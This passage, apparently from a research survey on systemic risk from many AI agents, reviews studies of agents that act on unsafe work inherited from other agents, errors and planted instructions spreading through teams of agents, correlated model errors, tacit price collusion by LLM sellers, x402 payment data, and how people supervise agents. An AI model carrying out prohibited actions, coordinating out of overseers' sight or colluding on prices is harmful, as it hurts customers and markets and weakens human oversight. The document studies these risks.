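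| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent's response to a direct request did not reliably predict what it did with inherited work. GLM 5.3 carried out the prohibited action in 4 of 20 scenarios when someone asked for it, and in 11 when it was the next step of a job in progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash acted safely on the direct request but harmfully on the inherited work in nine scenarios, and did the reverse in none. Qwen's total differed by only one scenario between the two conditions, but it already obeyed nearly every direct request.

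Each percentage comes from one run of each scenario. Zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the figures for normal tasks don't show that agents rarely go wrong by themselves. Some harmless runs were still failures. When DeepSeek V4 Flash inherited only part of the earlier work, it never took the prohibited action, but it always stalled or ran out of time instead of completing the task safely.

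Wu and colleagues studied this question because of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents and confirmed that, under one default setting, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data, although the researchers gave the receiving run the address. In the 20 scenarios, they produced the unsafe work with a model whose refusals had been weakened, then passed it to the recipient themselves. They state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade. Their experiment measures how often a recipient acts on an unsafe plan, but not how often such a plan arises, whether it reaches another agent, or whether that agent passes it on.

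### How the layout of a team matters

Niu and colleagues came closest to measuring a branching ratio. Six copies of the model Grok 4.3 answered questions with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 per cent. The researchers made one copy send its neighbours a false answer labelled as 80 per cent reliable. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the false answer when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five.

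The ratio therefore seems to pass 1 somewhere between two and four neighbours. In all 420 decisions, however, the model accepted the claim from whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six private sources were labelled less than 80 per cent reliable, so a third of the neighbours accepted the error in every layout. As the researchers acknowledge, they in effect chose the transmission rate when they wrote the labels. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it can't show how readily an agent accepts a false claim when nobody has told it how reliable the claim is.

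On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. When each agent had five neighbours, the error reached an average of 1.67 agents in total, the same number as in the first step. By then every agent had heard the false answer, and those that had rejected it were not asked again. In this small group, the error therefore spread no further after the first step, even though its first-step average was well above 1.

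In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three agents grade each other's answers and measured whether a grader's preference for a style of reasoning, such as working step by step, spread to the agent it graded. Liu multiplied the effects of three successive links in a chain and found that only about 1.3 per cent of the original influence remained. When all three agents graded one another, the diversity of their reasoning styles fell by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent on a standard measure. Liu describes the chain as suppressing preferences and the fully connected group as a cascade.

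These conclusions rest on small effects. When Liu replaced the graders with coin flips, the agents' preferences shifted by similar amounts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Liu's measure of a cascade also counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so any influence between agents pushes the total above the threshold of 1, and even the coin flips scored about 1.19. A more practical result is that three graders voting together shifted an agent's preferences about 69 per cent less than one grader did, because their individual tastes partly averaged out.

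Shen and colleagues (2025), whose results Niu and colleagues summarise, inserted correct and incorrect outputs into teams of agents and traced their effect on the final answer. Teams with a moderate number of links between agents blocked errors while still letting useful information through. Other studies that Wu and colleagues review found that teams cope better with a faulty agent if members challenge each other's work or an inspector reads their messages, but that defences against instructions that spread between agents can also make agents cooperate less well. A firm deciding how to connect its agents therefore has to count the corrections that fail to get through as well as the errors.

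### The same mistakes without any messages

Cutting every link between agents would stop contagion, but they could still fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

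Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models get only the hard ones wrong, and a hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer. The cause makes little difference to an owner of many agents if real decisions also have tempting wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because firms ought to agree about applicants who can't do the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer than 20 independent chances, and a timber supplier that deals with 20 purchasing agents could be in the same position.

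A formula from survey statistics converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time. The best single model managed 71.8 per cent, and nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. At this correlation, no number of further judges could be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

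Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Forecasting has clearer right answers and shows a similar pattern. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did slightly worse than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models. By the formula above, consulting three such models gives the equivalent of 1.2 independent opinions.

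These results make it tempting to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

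If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the figure is 9.8 per cent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 per cent. Improving the checkers so that each accepts 15 per cent of false claims would help more, reducing the figure to 6.8 per cent even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

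Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading each model's verdicts on claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the verdicts, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. Using models from different families is therefore weak protection against shared errors.

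Other kinds of difference may be more useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much structure the answers of 38 models shared by testing how well a compression program could shorten them together, after allowing for length and character frequency. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure had fewer wrong answers in common on all ten groups of tests, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in what the answers meant predicted no such benefit once the researchers accounted for structure.

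Most of this evidence comes from questions with a short list of answers, while a purchasing agent writes messages and chooses among many possible actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment closer to such work, in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. According to that paper, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five gained less than half of what independent programs would have gained. The effect may be larger still in the worst cases, where every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that correlations between pairs understate how often this happens, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in open-ended mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed together.

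These experiments give good reason to doubt that using ten foundation models would cut the expected shortfall from 51 to about 12, as the common-shock formula suggested for models that fail independently. They don't provide a better estimate, because a test question that every model gets wrong shows that the models share a weakness, but not how often a shock will expose that weakness in thousands of agents.

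### Prices that rise without an agreement

The vending-machine agents that formed cartels could write to each other, but sellers can also keep prices high without communicating if each learns that cutting its price will start a price war. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can do this in a simulated market with two sellers. The programs learned only from their own past results and settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, before both returned to the high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such prices depends on the timing of moves and on what sellers can observe. Some economists have argued that in many such simulations the programs had stopped experimenting too soon, so high prices alone don't prove coordination.

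In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although nobody had mentioned coordination. Innocuous changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the agents' written plans included concerns about price wars.

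Lee of Pusan National University, who did not co-author the paper on financial stability, extended the experiment to four sellers and four models. A product costs 1.00 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so each has a reason to undercut the others. The agents could not communicate. Each saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own results, plus a short note it had written to itself.

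When all four sellers ran the same Claude model, they captured 79 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Gemini sellers captured 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and they lost business, so their customers didn't benefit either. Lee used the cheapest model from each company with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for their stronger models.

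Mixing the models did not, on average, lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only a market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets by pricing a few cents below the others, while Gemini, which had raised prices, earned less than both DeepSeek and Claude. A regulator that looked for the seller that first raised the price would often miss the one that profited from it.

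Older pricing software provides evidence from real markets. In a study that Lee cites, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted such software, but not when only one had. This makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as artificial. Competition law generally depends on finding an agreement, and there may not be one in these markets.

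### Herding in simulated trading

Traders herd when they follow others instead of their own information, and people have done so in many financial bubbles. In Hansen and Lee's Federal Reserve study, AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). In a classic laboratory market, people tend to push the price of an asset far above what it will pay out and then crash it. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders in this kind of market usually kept the price close to the asset's real value, whether they all ran the same model or competed against other models.

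*AI Agent Observability in Finance* also lists contrary results. One simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents produced bubbles as optimistic beliefs spread among them, and a laboratory market of GPT agents produced similar swings. Language models also copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in the text they were reading. The results may differ because of what the agents can see. An agent with good private information has less reason to follow the crowd than one that constantly reads other people's opinions. The survey found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

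Reducing herding would not be enough to make a market of agents safe, because agents can also act alike when they respond to the same information. For example, a thousand agents might read the same false report about a timber company and sell its shares within a minute without copying one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, λ, the strength of the agents' reaction to one another, could be zero while the common shock causes all the damage. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a simulation that fits this pattern, in which agents with similar instructions traded alike. None of the trading results tests the conjecture that λ rises under stress.

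### From a laboratory rate to a branching ratio

The contagion experiments have measured one of the two factors in the branching ratio, the chance of transmission per contact. In the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, this chance was about one in two for selected messages and susceptible models. The researchers chose the other factor, the number of contacts. If an infected agent meets three others and has a 50 per cent chance of passing on an instruction at each meeting, the ratio is 1.5 and the outbreak can grow. If only 40 per cent of the agents in the market run a susceptible model and the rest are immune, the ratio falls to 0.6, even though the chance of transmission to a susceptible agent is still 50 per cent.

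The laboratory rate also differs from the real one because Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the messages that spread best. An ordinary mistake that nobody designed to spread might spread much less than those messages did, and a determined attacker with better methods might produce messages that spread more. Neither rate has been measured.

Shared errors make contagion harder to measure in the field. Suppose ten other agents over-order oak on the same afternoon as the furniture maker's agent. Attributing all ten errors to that agent would give a branching ratio of 10, but the true ratio could be zero if they all misread the same price list. Wu and colleagues included normal tasks for comparison, so they could see how often an agent does harm without exposure, but records from real markets seldom include such a comparison.

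Agents that run the same model also violate the epidemic formula's assumption that each contact has an independent chance of transmission. Suppose one planted message in five works on every copy of a model and the other four work on none. The average chance of transmission is 20 per cent, and with ten contacts the average branching ratio is 2. But four messages in five would not spread at all and the fifth could reach every connected copy, so an average measured in the laboratory would not describe either outcome.

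Finally, most of these experiments ended after a fixed number of turns or meetings, whereas a real agent keeps running until someone notices a fault. Suppose an affected agent meets one new agent a day and has a 20 per cent chance of passing on the fault at each meeting. If its owner checks and resets it every evening, the branching ratio (the average number of agents to which it passes the fault) is 0.2. If the owner checks once a week, the ratio is 1.4. Less frequent checks can therefore allow a fault to spread when it would otherwise have died out, even if the agents and their messages are the same.

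## What records and surveys show about agents in use

Blockchain payments are the easiest part of agents' real-world activity to measure, because anyone can read the ledger. To study the rest, including how closely people watch their agents, researchers depend on developers' own data, public documents and surveys.

### How an agent pays with x402

x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025, lets software pay for a single request, such as one for a share price. It uses code 402, which has long been the standard web server code for "Payment Required", though hardly any servers used it. The agent asks for the data, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent then signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company known as a facilitator checks the authorisation, sends it to the blockchain and pays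 the transaction fee. The agent needs no bank card and no account with the seller.

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 100 million x402 payments, worth $24 million, in the first seven months as a sign of rapid adoption, but payment counts can overstate adoption because anyone with two wallets can pay themselves. The facilitator covers the fee, so a million such payments cost almost nothing, and they raise a service in public rankings that count completed payments.

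### How much of the payment traffic is genuine

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined every x402 payment the researchers could identify on Base, the blockchain Coinbase developed, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The researchers found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.

The usual signs of fake trading were of little use, because genuine agents also pay identical tiny sums at all hours, and one company may fund hundreds of their wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever left the payer's own group of wallets. The ledger lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction, so they took the payer's address from the signed authorisation. They then traced where the payers' money had come from and where the recipients sent it next. They grouped wallets that shared a distinctive source of funds or had suspiciously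 similar addresses.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same group, which was not completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Ling and colleagues call only the first row fictitious. Most of it came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The second row includes lnpay, an operator whose 337 wallets started with $40 or $50 each and made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet. That wallet returned 98 per cent of the money to the original funder, so the operation cost lnpay about $7,000. Such payments could reflect real purchases if a platform holds wallets for its customers and settles their bills internally,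 but they can't count as trade between independent parties.

So at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was genuine. Only $187,861 went from buyers outside a seller's group to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. That figure could be too high, because the method may have missed links between some of those buyers and sellers, or too low, because it leaves out services that don't advertise in the catalogue.

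The furniture maker's purchasing agent, with its budget of $50,000 a month, would spend about $460,000 over the same 280 days. The lower figure is less than half of that amount, and the upper figure is about 44 times as much.

Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, because people and ordinary scripts can also use x402. Payers of catalogue services tended to be active at particular times of day, while the wallets in operators' groups paid around the clock. Ling and colleagues regard a daily rhythm as a sign of human demand. If they are right, a person may have prompted many of the purchases that look most genuine.

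Raw counts also misrepresent growth. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581, while monthly payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January, the day the main facilitator introduced a fee, although some large groups of wallets shut down in the same weeks.

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, or about 388,000 a day. They describe an active market of frequent, small payments, but they didn't filter out payments between wallets run by the same operator. According to Ling and colleagues, a single payer and recipient had raised the daily count by about 395,000 in June. A daily count of this size therefore can't establish that a market exists, even if that pair was no longer active in July. The payments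 averaged 5.5 cents and totaled $639,049, slightly less than thirteen purchasing agents like the furniture maker's would spend in a month.

### Registered agents

An agent that buys from an unknown seller needs some way to judge the seller. ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of AI agents, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent and link the entry to a file describing its services, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. By 3 August, Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered agents on 26 blockchains.

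Few of these entries describe an agent that offers a service. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations up to 13 May on the three busiest blockchains. They found a valid file listing at least one service for 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base, or about 12,000 agents in total. A listed service may not work. On Ethereum, more than half of the entries had no file, and nearly half of all registrations came from transactions that registered several agents at once.

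Even the number of entries is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues counted only 40,591 there in August. The counts may differ because Xiong and colleagues read the registrations directly from the blockchain, while Jin and colleagues used summary statistics from a public registry service.

Registered agents have very little traceable income. On Base, agents with at least one x402 payment received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. Their true income may be higher, because Xiong and colleagues could link a payment to an agent only if no other agent used the same wallet. They had to leave out payments through a shared escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the seller has done the work. An agent could earn a good income through escrow and appear to have none.

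Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other AI systems. Between January and August 2026, 445 of the wallets sent at least one transaction, with an average of 196 each. The researchers couldn't classify about half of the transactions. Of the rest, 31 per cent were trades, and most of the others transferred tokens or gave permission to transfer them. These records are better evidence of activity than a registration, but they don't show who was acting. If the register named no separate wallet for an agent, the researchers used its owner's, so some transactions may be the owner's own. The researchers also didn't add up the money involved.

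Ratings on the register don't reliably show which agents to trust. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. For half of the agents with scores out of 100, one more top rating would be enough to lift the average to 90, and on Base it would cost about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6 per cent of the reviewers on Base as coordinated because their wallets shared a source of funds. This isn't proof of coordination, as one platform may fund many unrelated users. Without the flagged reviewers, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have no rating left. A purchasing agent that chose suppliers by these ratings would be easy to mislead, and so would every other agent that used the same register.

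### Agents that trade

Press coverage of trading agents has gone further than the research. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, started from about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects with an AI label and found 1,035 that presented themselves as trading or investment agents. They then examined ten prominent ones, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a study of more than 1,900 projects had found no clear sign of autonomous trading on most platforms, which wrongly suggests that the researchers checked each project.

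Of the ten, three actively traded pooled money, two used passive strategies such as earning interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four had public wallet addresses, but even for those, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether software or a person had started a given trade. Autonomy is therefore hard to verify, and it is unclear how many of the other projects have it. Interviews support their doubts. The developers of ElizaOS, one of the two main software frameworks for such agents, told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, and the team behind the other, Virtuals Protocol, said that few of its agents were advanced. Yu and colleagues work partly for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain, so they had no obvious reason to downplay the sector.

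Much of the money associated with trading agents is not under their control. Many projects sell a token, a tradable digital asset whose price reflects what buyers hope the project will become. Tokens of the best-known project, Eliza, were worth $2.7 billion at their peak, but its treasury, the money available for trading, never exceeded $23 million and had fallen to $138,957 by the end of November 2025. Another project, Giza, had 30,000 agents managing $6.9 million, an average of about $230 each.

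By the end of February 2026, people who held the tokens of eleven projects had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the projects' treasuries were $34.3 million in profit. This widely quoted loss is also not a trading loss by agents. Yu and colleagues tracked 925,323 wallets. They treated every increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's price and every decrease as a sale, then valued whatever remained at the latest price.

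The total is a poor guide to the typical holder's loss, which ranged from nothing to about $30, depending on the project. About $166 million of the total comes from a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, based on its average loss multiplied by its number of holders. One of its wallets lost $56.7 million. The loss estimates count gifts and transfers as purchases, so a wallet that received free tokens at the peak would show a large loss even though its owner had paid nothing. The fall in prices is more certain, averaging 93 per cent from the tokens' peaks.

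None of these studies covers trading inside private accounts. The OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's model, began letting customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts to trade. An exchange can match orders in its own books without recording each one on a blockchain. Agents might therefore control far more money in such accounts than in all the public wallets researchers have examined, and nobody outside the exchanges could tell.

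### How closely users watch

The best usage data on how people supervise agents come from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. These figures cover interactive sessions, not agents that start on a schedule with nobody present. They also predate several generations of models.

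By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of runs, against 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring as they gain experience.

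That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment. In the other 91 per cent of runs, the user may have been watching with approval or not watching at all. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Also, 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The approvals that experienced users gave up may have provided little protection anyway. Willison argues that people tire of clicking "OK" every few steps, and that this won't lead to safe behaviour.

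Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a manager can't test a timber order that way before paying for it.

Anthropic's second sample contained 998,481 individual actions, about half of them in software engineering. The company had Claude classify each action from its context. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones, where mistakes would be harder to spot.

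In the sample, 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Most may be as minor as an email to a customer. If an agent took irreversible actions at this average rate, independently of one another, it would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one in a task of 100 actions.

Claude rated one group of actions, cryptocurrency trades made for profit, 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't see whether the trades were real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed them later in the customer's software. It also examined each action in isolation, so it couldn't have noticed an agent splitting a $10,000 purchase into six small orders.

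Problem reports from developers are less reassuring about the software around agents. Jin and colleagues used language models to sort 377 reports from 75 public projects that connect agents to blockchains. Missing security controls were the most common complaint, with 118 reports, including one about a tool that let an agent run any command on its computer. Another 68 concerned poor monitoring. One developer, for example, couldn't match an agent's request to the transaction it caused. Just over half of the reports received a substantive response. People report problems and not successes, so these numbers don't measure what share of projects is unsafe. The reports do show that an owner who wants to supervise an agent may lack the records to do it.

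### What developers disclose

For most commercial agents, outsiders have only the information the developer publishes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for details such as approval requirements, emergency stops and safety tests, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four sent substantive comments.

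The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, had been published for four of the 30 agents. A test of the model alone can miss faults in the software around it. According to *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026), 23 of the 30 showed no sign of independent testing.

The Index measures what a buyer could find out before giving an agent a company login, which for most of these agents is very little about safety. An agent with a blank entry may still have safeguards. A bank's software supplier, for example, may have good controls and describe them only to customers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a filled entry is not evidence that a safeguard works.

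The Index also grades autonomy by the user's role, from Level 1, where the user directs the work, to Level 5, where the user only observes. The AI Agent Index website puts chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 to 5. Agents for business processes are at Level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them, but at Levels 3 to 5 once they are running. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), incoming emails or database changes often trigger these agents automatically. A manager who approved every step of the design may therefore be absent when the agent acts.

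Nearly all 30 agents in the Index rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This exposes many products to the same shocks, but the Index doesn't show how much money or how many users depend on each family, so it can't be used to estimate how large such a shock would be. It also excludes agents that companies build for their own use and agents that do only one kind of work, such as trading or purchasing.

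### AI decisions inside financial firms

Financial regulators can ask firms about systems that outsiders can't usually see. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services – 2024*, a survey by two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that 75 per cent of the firms surveyed already used AI. Of the AI uses, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent made decisions fully autonomously.

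The survey was published in November 2024, before most of the agents described here existed, and its definition of AI includes older methods such as fraud scoring. The 2 per cent figure is therefore useful as a starting point but a poor estimate for today. Firms also described their own systems, and some may have counted routine sign-offs as supervision.

Regulators can't survey agent owners they can't find. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) points out that anonymous developers already deploy agents on decentralised networks, and that nobody has good data on how much these agents do. Wu also writes that most agents that transact on blockchains have limits on what they can spend or do, but the source is a report by Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange.

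Counting uses also does not measure how much each one controls. If a firm uses AI for 50 purposes and one of them involves a system that acts without a person, 2 per cent of its uses are autonomous, whether that system sorts the post or pays every supplier.

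## Case reports of automated failures that outran their supervisors

Surveys and payment records help estimate how many agents are in use, but they rarely show what happens after one goes wrong, so researchers depend on case reports for that. Two of the best investigated cases predate modern AI agents and involve trading software that followed fixed rules. They show how a fault in an automated system can grow faster than people can diagnose it.

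### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, a mutual-fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The contracts' value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulators of shares and futures, investigated for almost five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their joint report.

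The program was designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had made a sale at least as large some months earlier, partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The rule failed because trading volume is a poor measure of how much people want to buy. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades rapidly and avoids large holdings. They soon began selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those trades alone. The E-Mini's price fell 3 per cent in four minutes and then a further 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

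Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had software that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many withdrew at once, some shares had no real buyers left and sold at placeholder quotes as low as a penny. Some buyers paid as much as $100,000 for a share.

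The pauses brought in human supervisors, as intended, who had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave their firms exposed, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger.

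Another automatic rule stopped the fall in futures. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, although the program kept selling until about 2:51. Individual shares did not steady until about 3:00, when enough people had finished their checks and returned to the market.

The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points but closed down 348. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, but someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. Still, over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. Regulators responded with circuit breakers for individual shares.

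People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, found no evidence that high-frequency trading had played a role and concluded that automated trading had steadied the market. A 2014 CFTC report concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with trying to mislead others by placing orders he planned to cancel. The CFTC held him at least partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

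Sarao's orders came to about $200 million, or some 8 per cent of the buying interest in the E-Mini at 2:30. He had allegedly been using such methods since 2009, so they can hardly explain the crash by themselves. The large sale doesn't fully explain it either, because the market was already fragile, with buying interest in the E-Mini down 55 per cent since the morning. Most plausibly, several pressures hit a weak market at once, and traders' automated reactions amplified all of them. Regulators had records of the trades and were still revising their account of the cause five years later, so a supervisor with only a few minutes would have had little chance of finding it.

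### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its routing software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, where each completed trade committed the firm's money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong. It is a settlement, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

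A technician installing an update on eight servers missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that had once switched that code on. The old code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the code. When customers' orders reached the missed server, it kept sending out orders because the old code no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled.

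In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors traded at distorted prices. While the system was still trading, Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This caused the old code to run on those servers too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

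Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing blocked orders that exceeded the limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when volume was high.

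Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. People were monitoring the system live, but they had no procedure for when to disconnect it, and no automatic rule did so. Knight stopped sending the orders only after 45 minutes.

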